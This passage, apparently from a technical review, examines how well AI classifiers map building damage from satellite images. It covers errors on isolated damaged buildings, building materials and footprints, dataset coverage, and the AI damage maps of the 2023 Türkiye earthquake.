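In October 2026, Guo and colleagues at Wuhan University published a much larger test on real buildings. They compared nine classifiers, including the xView2 winner, MambaBDA, and Hasan and Yeum's model, on the 53,850 labelled buildings in the xBD test set. They scored every model on the same building footprints, so failing to find a building could not affect the result. The test images came from the same disasters as the training images, which makes this test easier than one on disasters left out of training.

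The researchers counted as neighbours all buildings whose centres lay within 64 pixels, or about 30 metres at the usual image resolution. They then sorted the buildings into groups:

| Group | Rule | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with neighbours | At least 75% of neighbours have the same damage level | 43,056 |
| Isolated damaged | Damaged, with fewer than 25% of neighbours damaged | 704 |
| Isolated intact | Intact, with at least 75% of neighbours damaged | 544 |
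| Different damage level | Damaged, with at least 25% of neighbours damaged but fewer than 25% at the same level | 694 |
| Mixed | None of the above | 2,216 |
| No neighbours | No other building within 64 pixels | 6,636 |

The models' overall scores were nearly the same, with macro-F1, which weights every damage level equally, ranging from 0.786 to 0.822. Every model correctly classified at least 94% of the buildings whose damage level matched that of their neighbours.

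Among isolated buildings, by contrast, the models found only 50% to 68% of the damaged ones, even when any damage level counted as correct. They left 57% to 78% of the intact ones unmarked. The average of these two rates was between 61% and 67% for every model, while labelling every building damaged, or every building intact, would give 50%. Models that found more of the damaged buildings generally also marked more intact ones as damaged, as happens when the threshold for calling a building damaged is lowered.

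Overall scores can hide this weakness because isolated damaged buildings make up only 1.3% of the test set. The xView2 winner had the highest macro-F1 of the nine models but came fifth on isolated buildings. Guo and colleagues want benchmarks to report results separately for buildings that agree and disagree with their neighbours. Cioppa and colleagues also argue for several scores instead of one aggregate.

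Some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors. If an annotator wrongly marks an intact house in an intact street as damaged, it is counted as an isolated damaged building. About three quarters of xBD's buildings are undamaged, so the test set probably contains roughly 41,000 undamaged ones. If annotators wrongly marked 1% of those as damaged, up to about 400 of the 704 cases in the isolated group could be false. The grouping alone therefore cannot show how much the models rely on the neighbourhood.

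### Moving a building to another neighbourhood

Isolated damage might also be harder to see, for example because it is slighter. To find out whether the surroundings themselves change the answer, Guo and colleagues moved buildings without altering their pixels:

1. They selected 500 damaged and 500 intact buildings that agreed with their neighbours.
2. They cut each building out of the before and after images, with a rim of 4 pixels, or about 2 metres.
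3. They pasted it onto empty ground in another test image. Damaged buildings went among intact ones, and intact buildings went among buildings that were destroyed or had major damage.
4. They ran the classifiers again and counted a building as "called damaged" if the model's probability of any damage was above 0.5.

The researchers report results for seven of the nine models and leave out floods, for which xBD's damage levels depend on the surrounding water. When they moved a damaged building among intact ones, the models called it damaged in only 11% to 23% of cases. An intact building moved among damaged ones was called damaged in 73% to 87% of cases. When the researchers erased the building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models assigned damage to 56% to 89% of the empty sites.

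This is strong evidence that a building's surroundings affect the models' decisions, but the percentages do not predict error rates in the field. The models missed 77% to 89% of the moved damaged buildings, compared with 32% to 50% of the real isolated ones. One likely reason for the gap is that rubble spreads more than 2 metres from a collapsed house, so cutting the building out leaves some of the evidence behind. A visible edge around the pasted building might also look like a change, which could add to the false alarms but would not explain why the models stopped detecting damage.

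The researchers also trained a model that received only each building and the 4-pixel rim around it. It labeled 90% to 91% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, but only 4% to 5% of the moved intact ones, so the damaged buildings' own pixels contained enough evidence of the damage.

This model still missed 38% to 46% of the real isolated buildings that were destroyed, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed areas, so relying on the neighbourhood cannot be the only cause. Guo and colleagues suggest that isolated damage is too rare in the training data, with 4,742 examples, and may look different from the wide debris fields of a destroyed district. Labelling errors could also contribute.

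### Why this is a distribution-shift problem

A model that relies on its surroundings can do well for as long as damage is as clustered as in its training data. In xBD's non-flood disasters, only 10% of damaged buildings have mostly intact surroundings. In İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, 75 of the 176 damaged or destroyed buildings did, or 43%. Recall can therefore fall even if the model is no worse at recognising either kind of damage:

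overall recall = s × recall on isolated damage + (1 − s) × recall on other damage

Suppose a model finds 60% of isolated damaged buildings and 95% of the rest. If 10% of damaged buildings are isolated, the model finds about 92% of all damaged buildings. If 43% are isolated, it finds 80%, so the share it misses more than doubles.

Earthquakes are particularly likely to leave damaged buildings among intact ones, because neighbouring buildings of different construction can respond very differently to the same shaking. Hasan and Yeum measured clustering in xBD with Moran's I, a statistic that is near 0 when damage levels are scattered at random and higher when similar levels occur together. The median for training images was 0.51 for tsunamis but 0.01 for Mexico City, the only event they class as an earthquake. The median for the Mexico City test images was 0.29, so clustering can vary widely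 within one disaster. Isolated damage also occurs at the edge of a tornado's track, after gas explosions and after missile strikes.

The gap between 10% and 43% may partly reflect different labelling. The İslahiye labels come from *BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), which combined maps that experts had drawn mainly from images and partly from field visits. It changed "possibly damaged" to "intact" unless structural damage was clear, and replaced labels that covered a whole block with a label for each building. Both steps could make damage look more scattered.

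### When the neighbourhood is useful evidence

Models need some information about a building's surroundings. For floods, xBD's definition of damage includes them. In other disasters, the surroundings can reveal damage that isn't visible on the roof. Melamed and colleagues give an example of a building whose damage level can only be determined from the area around it. They also show the opposite case, an intact building surrounded by wreckage.

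Human analysts use the surroundings too. IWG-SEM's *Building Damage Assessment Chapter* (2018), a set of guidelines from an international working group on emergency mapping, allows analysts to infer damage from nearby features such as debris or traces of flowing water. They should then label the building "possibly damaged", so that map users know the judgement is uncertain. Users don't get that warning if a classifier labels the building simply "damaged".

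The best evidence for using neighbours is that doing so improved Hasan and Yeum's results on disasters left out of training. This makes sense if unfamiliar roofs make the evidence from each building less reliable, because several uncertain readings from one street can be more informative than one. But the way a model combines those readings matters. A standard network that linked each building to its neighbours achieved less than a third of the improvement, and its F1 for undamaged buildings fell from 0.61 to 0.57. Hasan and Yeum's model gives distant neighbours less weight and is penalised during training when its errors cluster together.

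Hasan and Yeum did not score isolated buildings separately, but Guo and colleagues included a version of Hasan and Yeum's model among the nine models they tested. It found 56% of isolated damaged buildings, which was below average, and left 78% of isolated intact ones unmarked, the highest share of the nine. Its average of the two rates was the second highest. Explicitly using neighbours therefore did not make it worse overall on isolated buildings than the other models, which also receive the surroundings as part of the image.

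Research on general image models also suggests that models become less accurate on ordinary images when they learn to rely less on context. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, trained a general image model on images with misleading context. Its accuracy on new kinds of misleading image rose from 35% to 78%, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 14 percentage points.

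### Adding two models that rely less on the surroundings

Guo and colleagues propose combining the existing classifier with two others. The first, the building-only type described above, receives an enlarged image of the building in which everything more than 4 pixels from the footprint is black.

The second receives a wider image that includes the surroundings. In half of its training examples, the researchers replaced those surroundings with those of another building in the same disaster but kept the original damage label. Half of the replacements came from around damaged buildings. This made the surroundings a much less reliable guide to the label, so the model had to rely more on the building. The researchers also showed it buildings whose condition differed from that of their neighbours five times as often as usual.

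The software combines the three models by multiplying the probabilities they give to each damage level and choosing the level with the highest product. Suppose there are only two levels, and the existing classifier gives a 0.20 probability of damage, the building-only model 0.90 and the swap-trained model 0.70. The product is 0.126 for "damaged" and 0.024 for "intact", so the building counts as damaged. If the existing classifier had given 0.02, the products would have been 0.013 and 0.029, and the building would have counted as intact. The two added models can therefore correct the existing classifier's mistakes more easily when it is less confident.

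For floods, the researchers use the existing classifier alone, because the combination lowered the flood scores of five of the nine models. They argue that the hazard is always known when mapping begins. But a hurricane can cause wind damage on one street and flooding on the next, so a single setting for the whole event may not suit both.

The ranges below cover all nine models in the first three rows and seven models in the others:

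| Measure on xBD and xFBD | Existing models | With the two added models |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.786–0.822 | 0.796–0.825 |
| Isolated damaged buildings found | 50–68% | 59–66% |
| Isolated intact buildings left unmarked | 57–78% | 68–80% |
| Moved damaged buildings still called damaged | 11–23% | 42–54% |
| Moved intact buildings called damaged | 73–87% | 27–44% |
| Pasted damaged buildings found in xFBD | 1–6% | 13–39% |

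Most of the improvement on real buildings came from fewer false alarms among isolated intact ones. Five models detected more of the isolated damaged buildings, one detected the same share and three detected slightly fewer. With the correction, every model still missed more than a third of them. The gains in the relocation test are much larger, but that test closely resembles the model's swap training, so the results on real buildings are a better guide.

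Combining any three models tends to improve accuracy, so the researchers also tried adding two ordinary classifiers to the original one instead of the specialised pair. This raised macro-F1 from 0.785 to 0.799, slightly above the 0.796 reached with the specialised pair. But the average of the two rates for isolated buildings rose only from 0.669 to 0.674, compared with 0.701 for the specialised pair. The specialised models' design explains the gain on isolated buildings, but not the higher overall score.

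Training on synthetic images, as Melamed and colleagues had done, worked less well. The retrained classifier found 88% of the pasted buildings in xFBD, but on real isolated buildings it averaged 0.666, no better than before. It had probably learned to recognise the synthetic examples. The 45 real buildings in the earlier test closely resembled the training images, which may be why that success did not carry over.

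### The test in İslahiye

The researchers then tried the correction in İslahiye on three classifiers, all trained on xBD. One of them, ChangeOS, finds buildings and grades their damage together.

| Classifier | Macro-F1, before and after correction | Recall for destroyed buildings | False alarms among 38 intact buildings on the snowy outskirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeOS | 0.346 → 0.491 | 1% → 32% | 4 → 1 |
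| MambaBDA | 0.481 → 0.517 | 32% → 41% | 11 → 2 |
| xView2 winner | 0.467 → 0.515 | 31% → 42% | 3 → 1 |

The correction helped find more collapsed buildings and removed false alarms caused by snow. But the best corrected model still failed to label 58% of the destroyed buildings as destroyed. Some of these misses are less serious, because a collapsed building marked "damaged" would still appear on a damage map. Guo and colleagues do not give a separate detection rate for the 75 isolated buildings, so the test does not show how many of those the correction helped detect.

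Isolated damage remains harder to detect with radar. On BRIGHT, whose post-disaster images are radar, five other classifiers found only 8% to 12% of isolated damaged buildings. The correction reduced their false alarms but left detection at 7% to 11%. Used alone, the building-only model found just 12%, so removing the surroundings helps little when a single damaged building leaves such a weak radar signal.

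The method also needs accurate building footprints, because a 2-metre rim leaves little room for misalignment. In İslahiye, the post-earthquake image was up to 5 metres out of line with them, and the researchers shifted it to match before running the models.

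## Mud-brick walls, metal roofs and crowded settlements

How damage looks from above depends on the building material. A collapsed concrete building leaves slabs, sharp edges and strong shadows, while a collapsed mud-brick house leaves a heap of earth that can have much the same colour and texture as the yard around it. A model trained mainly on concrete and timber buildings may therefore mistake the heap for bare ground and miss the damage, but nobody appears to have published how often this happens.

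Models can also mistake undamaged buildings for damaged ones. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Sensing Extraction of Damaged Buildings in the Shigatse Earthquake, 2025*, trained a model on damaged houses in Tibet, many of them adobe (sun-dried mud brick). It wrongly marked some old buildings and some under renovation as damaged because their textures resembled damage. It also had trouble with houses that had irregular shapes before the earthquake. The researchers describe these errors but do not count them by cause.

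Satellites also miss cracked façades, as Cioppa and colleagues point out, and lower floors that collapse under an intact roof. Only ground inspections can show how many buildings have such damage.

Roofing also changes the signal. *Generating Material Maps to Map Informal Settlements*, a 2018 study, used survey answers about people's roofs to sort satellite pixels into metal, shingle and thatch. Thatch had a spectrum similar to dry vegetation, so some roofs are hard to distinguish from their surroundings even before a disaster. The researchers had no reference data on roofing to measure accuracy, and they did not study damage. After a storm, new metal sheets or tarpaulins change a roof's signal, and a tarpaulin can hide the hole beneath it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this misleads a damage classifier. Using radar, Chen and colleagues found that damaged buildings gave different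 signals in different disasters of the same type. They suggest building materials as one possible cause, alongside street layout and the angle of the sensor, but did not separate the effects of the three.

The merging of attached houses is better documented. Cioppa and colleagues note that methods that label individual pixels join neighbouring buildings into one shape when they have the same label, and Gupta and Shah saw this in their own model in 2020. Building footprints can also merge attached houses. Suppose six attached houses of equal size share one footprint and one of them collapses. About 17% of the pixels inside the outline then show damage. If the threshold for marking a building as damaged is 20%, the map leaves the whole row unmarked, and if it is 10%, the map marks the row as one damaged building. A relief agency could not work out from either result that one household in six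 has lost its home.

Wealthy countries have this problem as well. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026), which covers a drone exercise, shows a large American apartment complex that appears as a single building in Microsoft's footprint data.

### The 2025 earthquake in Dingri, Tibet

On 7 January 2025, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck Dingri County in the city of Shigatse. Many houses in its scattered villages are made of stone, wood and adobe and resist shaking poorly. Wu and colleagues mapped the damage as follows:

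1. They obtained images from two satellites, both taken four days after the earthquake. Beijing-3 images show details down to 0.3 metres and Gaofen-7 images down to 0.8 metres.
2. They checked OpenStreetMap footprints against an image from December 2024, compared them with the new images, and outlined the damaged buildings by hand.
3. They trained YOLO-E, a fast object detector, to find damaged buildings and mark their rough shapes.
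4. They used SAM2, a general model for outlining objects, to refine those shapes with the help of the checked footprints.

On 235 test images containing 336 damaged buildings, the system had a precision of 0.840 and a recall of 0.855. YOLOv8-Seg, an existing single model, did almost as well, with an F1 score of 0.845 against 0.847 for the combined system.

These scores show that a model can learn to recognise damage in a region with many adobe houses when it has local labels, but the scores are probably too high. The test images were a random tenth of a set of 2,353 that already included rotated and flipped copies, so versions of the same scene could appear in both training and testing. The labels also came from the satellite images, so the model was not penalised for missing damage hidden under a roof.

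Wu and colleagues looked more closely at two areas:

| Area | Damaged buildings | Found with Beijing-3 | Found with Gaofen-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuoguo and Kangqiong | 46 | 34 (74%) | 28 (61%) |
| Jiding and Jiweng | 116 | 96 (83%) | 62 (53%) |

Both satellites photographed the same houses on the same day, so the difference comes from the images. With the less detailed Gaofen-7 images, the model often merged a row of damaged houses into one. A rescue team would still find the row, but a planner would undercount the damaged homes.

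Crowding seems to matter even with the sharper images. In one part of Jiding and Jiweng, the model found 35 of 36 damaged buildings. In the other two parts, where damaged buildings were small and close together, it found 61 of 80. This is one of the few measurements of the problem, although the three parts may have differed in other ways.

The researchers then tried their method on the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, where the images mostly showed masonry buildings with regular shapes. They call the results in four areas satisfactory but publish no scores, and they mention missed buildings, false alarms and neighbouring buildings merged into one. They used Turkish images for both training and testing, so the trial suggests that the method can be retrained for another type of building. It does not show that a model trained on adobe works on masonry, or the reverse. To test the first, they would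 have had to run the Tibetan model in Türkiye without any Turkish labels.

### Which buildings xBD and BRIGHT contain

Eight of xBD's 19 disasters struck outside the United States. They are a volcanic eruption in Guatemala, two tsunamis in Indonesia, an earthquake in Mexico City, Hurricane Matthew in Haiti, monsoon floods in South Asia, and wildfires in Portugal and Australia. *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026) says xBD covers 15 countries, but the 19 disasters struck only about ten.

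xBD contains no earthquake in a rural area of mud-brick houses. Gupta and colleagues show the number of buildings for each disaster only in a chart, where Mexico City and Palu, Indonesia, stand out for having many buildings in a small area. *From Pixels to Semantics* counts 238 image pairs for Hurricane Matthew and 227 for the tornado in Moore, Oklahoma. *DeepDamageNet* (2024) found that Guatemala had the fewest images of the ten disasters in its training set.

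BRIGHT covers more of the world, including four African disasters. The table gives BRIGHT's published building counts and two scores, each averaged over the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested. The training data included other images from the same disaster for the first score but not for the second.

| Disaster | Buildings | Score with local training | Score when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
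| Beirut explosion, Lebanon, 2020 | 25,496 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Bata explosion, Equatorial Guinea, 2021 | 8,893 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Goma eruption, DR Congo, 2021 | 18,741 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Les Cayes earthquake, Haiti, 2021 | 18,918 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| La Palma eruption, Spain, 2021 | 30,239 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Marshall wildfire, United States, 2021 | 8,365 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| War in Ukraine, 2022 | 56,770 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
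| Türkiye earthquakes, 2023 | 135,033 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Kyaukpyu cyclone, Myanmar, 2023 | 8,052 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Maui wildfire, United States, 2023 | 3,995 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Morocco earthquake, 2023 | 6,269 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Derna flood, Libya, 2023 | 10,979 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Acapulco hurricane, Mexico, 2023 | 18,437 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Noto earthquake, Japan, 2024 | 8,153 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The counts add up to 358,340, about 26,000 fewer than the total Chen and colleagues give. More than a third of the buildings are in Türkiye, and none are in South America or Afghanistan. Neither dataset labels buildings by wall or roof material, so researchers cannot use the labels to calculate separate scores for mud brick or sheet metal.

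The earthquake in Morocco destroyed many mud-brick and stone houses. Models could achieve Morocco's score, the second highest of the held-out disasters, while detecting almost none of this damage. The score is the mean of four overlaps between the map and the reference labels, one each for background, intact, damaged and destroyed areas. Morocco's images contain only about 11 buildings each, so they are nearly all background. A model with an overlap of 0.99 for background and 0.70 for intact buildings would score (0.99 + 0.70 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.42 even if it found no damage at all. The Moroccan results include neither recall nor precision for damaged houses.

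### Footprints of small and crowded houses

In *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026) compared three global collections of building footprints with reference outlines in 135 places, many of them in poorer countries. They counted an outline as correct if it overlapped a real building closely enough, and ignored anything smaller than 20 square metres. Overture, one of the collections HASTE uses, did best, with a median precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.93. The weakest had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.45.

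Small outlines were much less reliable. Between 71% and 81% of those covering 20 to 40 square metres matched no reference building. Some may be sheds or fragments of larger houses, and others may be real homes missing from the reference data. A classifier will still assess each outline, so it can count one damaged house drawn in three pieces as three damaged houses.

The Global Building Atlas tended to miss smaller buildings. The median building it missed covered 63 square metres, compared with 98 for those it matched. In Overture, both medians were about 87. In Jamaica, Robinson and colleagues excluded anything smaller than 50 square metres, which avoids many false outlines but also leaves the smallest homes off the map.

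The evidence on crowding is mixed. Balogun and colleagues found that Overture's accuracy changed little with building density, and that coarser maps, which show only whether a grid square contains buildings, did better in dense places. But their densest category starts at 300 buildings per square kilometre, or three per hectare, so it groups ordinary suburbs with packed informal settlements. *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (2026) measured the area covered by buildings and found most products less accurate in dense urban areas. The results for coarser maps and for building area are compatible, because it is easier to tell that a crowded square contains buildings than to measure how much of it they cover.

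### Do poorer regions get worse maps?

The evidence for this is stronger for building footprints than for damage levels. All the products in *Global Building Area Estimation Products* performed worse in Africa and Asia. *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (2025) compared Microsoft's outlines with OpenStreetMap's in five cities. Balogun and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.84 in Houston and 0.46 in Caracas. Overlap measures agreement between the two datasets, either of which could be wrong.

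Maps are not always worse in a country's poorer neighbourhoods. *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases* (2024) examined four datasets of building footprints in Tanzania and the Philippines. In Tanzania, the chance that OpenStreetMap or Overture included a real building varied considerably with local wealth and population density. But the biases differed between datasets and between the two countries, so an agency cannot assume that a problem it finds in one place will appear in another.

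For damage levels, the Netherlands Red Cross study found no link between performance and region across 13 disasters. In a rough check using the BRIGHT scores, models with local training averaged 0.54 on the four disasters in the United States, Spain and Japan and 0.48 on the other ten. When the disasters were held out of training, the averages were 0.35 and 0.38, so models did poorly on unfamiliar disasters in rich and poor countries alike. This is weak evidence, because the score depends heavily on background and because three of the four disasters in the richer group were wildfires or eruptions, while most of the earthquakes were in the other group.

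In some poorer places, nobody has the data to calculate an error rate. Balogun and colleagues describe a test of building footprints in 28 cities that left out Africa because suitable official reference data were unavailable. *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021) measured a radar method's accuracy in Amatrice, Italy, but could not measure it in Sarpol-e-Zahab, Iran, after the 2017 earthquake, because the United Nations map of the city marked 683 potentially damaged buildings but not the undamaged ones. Without a record of undamaged buildings, the researchers could not count false alarms.

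There appears to be no published error rate for any AI damage map of the 2023 and 2025 earthquakes in Afghanistan. A relief agency that used one of these maps would have needed to label a validation sample itself to find out how far to trust the map.

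## Two AI maps of the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye

Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.8 and 7.7, struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria on 6 February 2023 and killed more than 55,000 people. Microsoft and Google each used AI to map the damage in some of the same Turkish cities, and the Turkish authorities also inspected buildings on foot. Researchers could therefore compare the two maps with each other and, to some extent, with the inspectors' findings.

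### How each team made its map

Microsoft worked with AFAD, Türkiye's disaster agency. *Turkey Earthquake Report* (Robinson, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) used images taken in the first three days to estimate that 3,849 buildings were damaged or destroyed in four cities. Kahramanmaraş was worst hit, with visible damage to 7.44% of its buildings. Planet, a satellite company that supplied some of the images, said that more than 160,000 people lived in or right next to the damaged buildings.

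The Microsoft model was first trained on xBD. The team then fine-tuned it on images of each affected area, in which people had labelled patches as background, damaged building or undamaged building. The software then calculated the percentage of each building footprint that the model had classified as damaged.

Google Research and the World Food Programme built the other model, SKAI. Google's analysts labelled images of the disaster, including 500 damaged buildings, and the model learned from these and from unlabelled images. The analysts then repeatedly spot-checked its output, added labels where it was wrong and retrained it. SKAI used the centre point of each building, rather than its outline, from Google's Open Buildings dataset and estimated the probability that the building had major damage or was destroyed.

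According to the World Food Programme, SKAI covered more than 265,000 buildings in Kahramanmaraş, İskenderun and Antakya in less than a week and identified over 7,000 as severely damaged or destroyed. Within a month, a team of five had assessed about 600,000 buildings and identified over 28,000 as severely damaged or destroyed. The agency reports an accuracy of more than 81%, which is hard to interpret. If damage was as rare as SKAI found, a map showing every building as undamaged would have been about 95% accurate, so the 81% probably comes from a sample with a much higher share of damaged buildings. The agency acknowledges that nobody extensively verified the map's effect on the relief effort.

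### From a number to a verdict

Both models gave each building a score, and someone had to choose the score at which a building counted as damaged. SKAI's developers set a separate threshold for each city, at the point where precision equalled recall on buildings that people had labelled. At that point there are as many false alarms as missed buildings, so the map marks the right number of buildings in the labelled sample as damaged, even if many of them are the wrong ones. This is useful for estimating a city's total damage, but it treats a missed building and a false alarm as equally harmful, which is hard to justify for most relief decisions.

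Microsoft's map gave a percentage for each building but did not classify buildings as damaged or undamaged. To compare the two maps, Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, counted a building as damaged if its percentage was above 40%. They call this a reasonable first estimate that still needs validation. Their results for Microsoft therefore depend partly on a cut-off that Microsoft did not choose. A lower cut-off might have found more of the damaged buildings but also produced more false alarms.

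### Do the maps agree?

Ramachandran and colleagues studied whether such maps could show which health facilities an earthquake has damaged. According to CrisisReady (2025), the research group behind the study, inspections on foot can take weeks, and smaller facilities often wait longest. The researchers collected the locations of hospitals and pharmacies from an open mapping project and those of dialysis centres from the Turkish Nephrological Institute. After removing duplicates and places they could not identify, they had 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies in Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun.

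The researchers gave each facility the same damage classification as the building at its location. Some locations were just outside Microsoft's building outlines, so the researchers also counted a facility as damaged if it was within 25 metres of the centre of a building that Microsoft's map marked as damaged.

Microsoft's map marked 51 of the 492 facilities and Google's marked 21. The study gives these totals, and the other figures in the table follow from them and from its measure of agreement:

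| | Marked by Google | Unmarked by Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by Microsoft | 13 | 38 | 51 |
| Unmarked by Microsoft | 8 | 433 | 441 |
| Total | 21 | 471 | 492 |

The maps gave the same verdict on 446 facilities, or 91%. But both left most facilities unmarked, so they would have agreed on most of them even if each had placed its marks at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

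The agreement expected by chance is the product of the shares that the two maps marked plus the product of the shares they left unmarked, or (51/492 × 21/492) + (441/492 × 471/492) = 0.8625. The observed agreement was 0.9065, so kappa is 0.0440 ÷ 0.1375 = 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers conventionally call 0.32 "fair", but that label overstates the agreement here. Of the 59 facilities marked on at least one map, only 13 were marked on both.

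Kappa was 0.41 for hospitals, 0.31 for pharmacies and 0 for dialysis centres. The two maps agreed on 12 of the 13 dialysis centres, since Microsoft's marked none and Google's marked one, but kappa is always 0 when one map marks nothing.

The differences between cities are harder to dismiss. Kappa was 0.36 in Antakya, 0.26 in Kahramanmaraş and only 0.05 in İskenderun, where an agency's list of damaged facilities would have depended largely on which map it used. Ramachandran and colleagues suggest that heavy damage made agreement easier in Antakya, or that the size and spacing of buildings differed between the cities. The first explanation fits Direct Relief's observation, in *After Disaster, AI Models Support Rapid Understanding of Health Facility Damage* (2025), that the estimates often diverged for facilities outside the worst-hit zones. But when few facilities in a city are marked as damaged,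 one or two can also change kappa substantially.

### Three damaged facilities out of seven

The researchers also compared both maps with reference labels for the hospitals and dialysis centres, since the maps could agree and both be wrong. Both had a recall of 42.9%. Specificity was 93.6% for Microsoft's map and 96.8% for Google's.

These percentages come from only 38 facilities, seven of them damaged. Each map found three of the seven. Microsoft's found all three damaged hospitals but none of the four damaged dialysis centres, while Google's found two of the hospitals and one of the dialysis centres. With so few damaged facilities, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 10% to 82%, so the results are consistent with a map that misses nearly all damaged facilities or one that finds four in five.

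The hospital results are weaker evidence than they seem, because two members of the research team used satellite images to decide which hospitals were damaged. The reviewers and the models could therefore miss the same hidden damage. Only the dialysis centres had reference labels from the ground, and one map found one of the four damaged centres while the other found none. The researchers had no reference labels for the pharmacies, which make up 92% of the facilities in the study.

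Larger comparisons also suggest that the image-based maps missed a lot of damage. *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) compares several maps with the environment ministry's ground survey of about 1.3 million buildings. It uses correlation, which is 1 when two sets of damage figures rise together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. Microsoft's map had a correlation of 0.62 with the Copernicus map, which experts drew from images, but only 0.29 with the ground survey.

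The Copernicus map, made by expert image readers, matched the same ground survey much more closely than Microsoft's model did, with a correlation of 0.65. This suggests that images can show at least some of what inspectors see on foot. Part of the difference may come from which buildings were compared, since the maps covered different areas and the researchers had to match points to outlines.

Even Copernicus's experts did not mark as destroyed 50.3% of the matched buildings that the ministry listed as collapsed, although their overall accuracy in separating collapsed from standing buildings was 96.1%. The true miss rate could be lower, because the ministry's list was a preliminary version from 20 February and the two organisations may have meant different things by "collapsed" and "destroyed". Microsoft's map contains a clearer error in Antakya, where it gave 0% to a building with badly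 damaged sides that the field team graded as having "very heavy damage", the second-highest of five grades.

A third automated map, made by the Netherlands Red Cross, had the same problem. In Antakya, it identified only 59% of the damage that the ministry found on site, according to *Complementarity of Field and Remote Sensing Based Damage Assessments* (Buznego Puerto, van den Homberg and colleagues, 2024). People who examined images taken in April found 24% more damage than the automated map had found in February. If both percentages refer to the same buildings, people still found only about 73% of the damage that the ministry did, and some of the increase could be buildings demolished between February and April.

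*Evaluating Urban Building Damage of 2023 Kahramanmaras, Turkey Earthquake Sequence* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used radar and estimated damage shares between 2.3 and 3.1 times Microsoft's in the same four cities. These estimates are not a good check on the number of missed buildings, because the study measured the damaged share of the urban area instead of counting buildings, and its low threshold also picked up changes in car parks. In the small areas it examined closely, the radar method detected 65 of the 97 buildings that Microsoft had marked.

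### Merged outlines, extra points and rubble

To find out what had gone wrong, Ramachandran and colleagues examined images of all the hospitals and dialysis centres and 12 of the pharmacies, 50 facilities in total:

| Problem | Facilities affected |
|---|---|
| The facility's location was wrong or ambiguous | 4 |
| Microsoft's outline merged several buildings | 13 |
| Google's map had several points on one building | 8 |
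| Google's point fell outside the building | 1 |
| One or both models misjudged the damage | 11 |

Merged outlines were the most common problem, and they can hide damage. With a 40% cut-off, a pharmacy that fills a third of a merged outline can collapse completely and still count as undamaged. Hospitals are larger and usually stand apart from other buildings, which probably helps explain why both maps did better on them.

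Google's points separated small, tightly packed buildings better, but large ones often received several points. If only one wing of a hospital is damaged, the point on that wing can make the whole hospital count as damaged. The two systems also counted different numbers of buildings. When the researchers divided the cities into small cells, the average cell contained 36 buildings in Microsoft's data and 98 in Google's.

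The most surprising errors, six of the 11 cases in which a model misjudged the damage, involved buildings that had collapsed completely. A human reviewer could see a large heap of rubble, but one or both models did not mark the building as damaged. The researchers think differences in the source or date of the images may partly explain these errors, and they recommend training the models specifically on destroyed buildings and rubble.

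In Microsoft's 2026 report on HASTE, the platform that grew out of this work, Robinson and colleagues cite the health-facility study and accept that the Türkiye map was conservative, in that it rarely marked undamaged buildings as damaged but missed damaged ones. They attribute this to how the software combined the model's output with the building footprints. When a building collapses sideways, much of its rubble lands outside its outline. The software measured damage only inside the outline, so it didn't count that rubble towards the building's damage, even if the model recognised it correctly.

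This is plausible for some of the collapsed buildings, but it cannot be the whole explanation. SKAI had the same recall even though it did not measure the damaged share of an outline. Merged outlines also make Microsoft's map miss damage, wherever the rubble falls. The building in Antakya with ruined sides got 0% because its damage was hard to see from above.

The 10- and 20-metre margins that HASTE now uses should catch more of the rubble, but they also take in more of the surroundings. For a house 10 metres square, a 10-metre margin increases the area measured from 100 to about 814 square metres, so the house makes up only an eighth of it. In a crowded street, most of the rest could be the neighbours' houses. An agency that relied on the figure from the wider margin would find more collapsed buildings, but it would also mark some intact buildings next to them as damaged.

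### Averaging over an area

Ramachandran and colleagues tried another way to avoid these errors, by assessing areas instead of individual buildings. They divided the cities into cells of 0.125 square kilometres, about 350 metres on each side, and calculated the share of buildings in each cell that a map marked as damaged. They counted every health facility in the quarter of cells with the highest shares as likely to be damaged.

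The next table converts the study's percentages into numbers of facilities. It also includes a simpler alternative that the researchers did not report, which counts a facility as damaged if either map marked its building.

| Method | Damaged facilities found, of 7 | Undamaged facilities marked, of 31 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, by building | 3 | 2 | 43% | 94% |
| Google, by building | 3 | 1 | 43% | 97% |
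| Either map, by building | 4 | 3 | 57% | 90% |
| Microsoft, by area | 5 | 4 | 71% | 87% |
| Google, by area | 4 | 5 | 57% | 84% |

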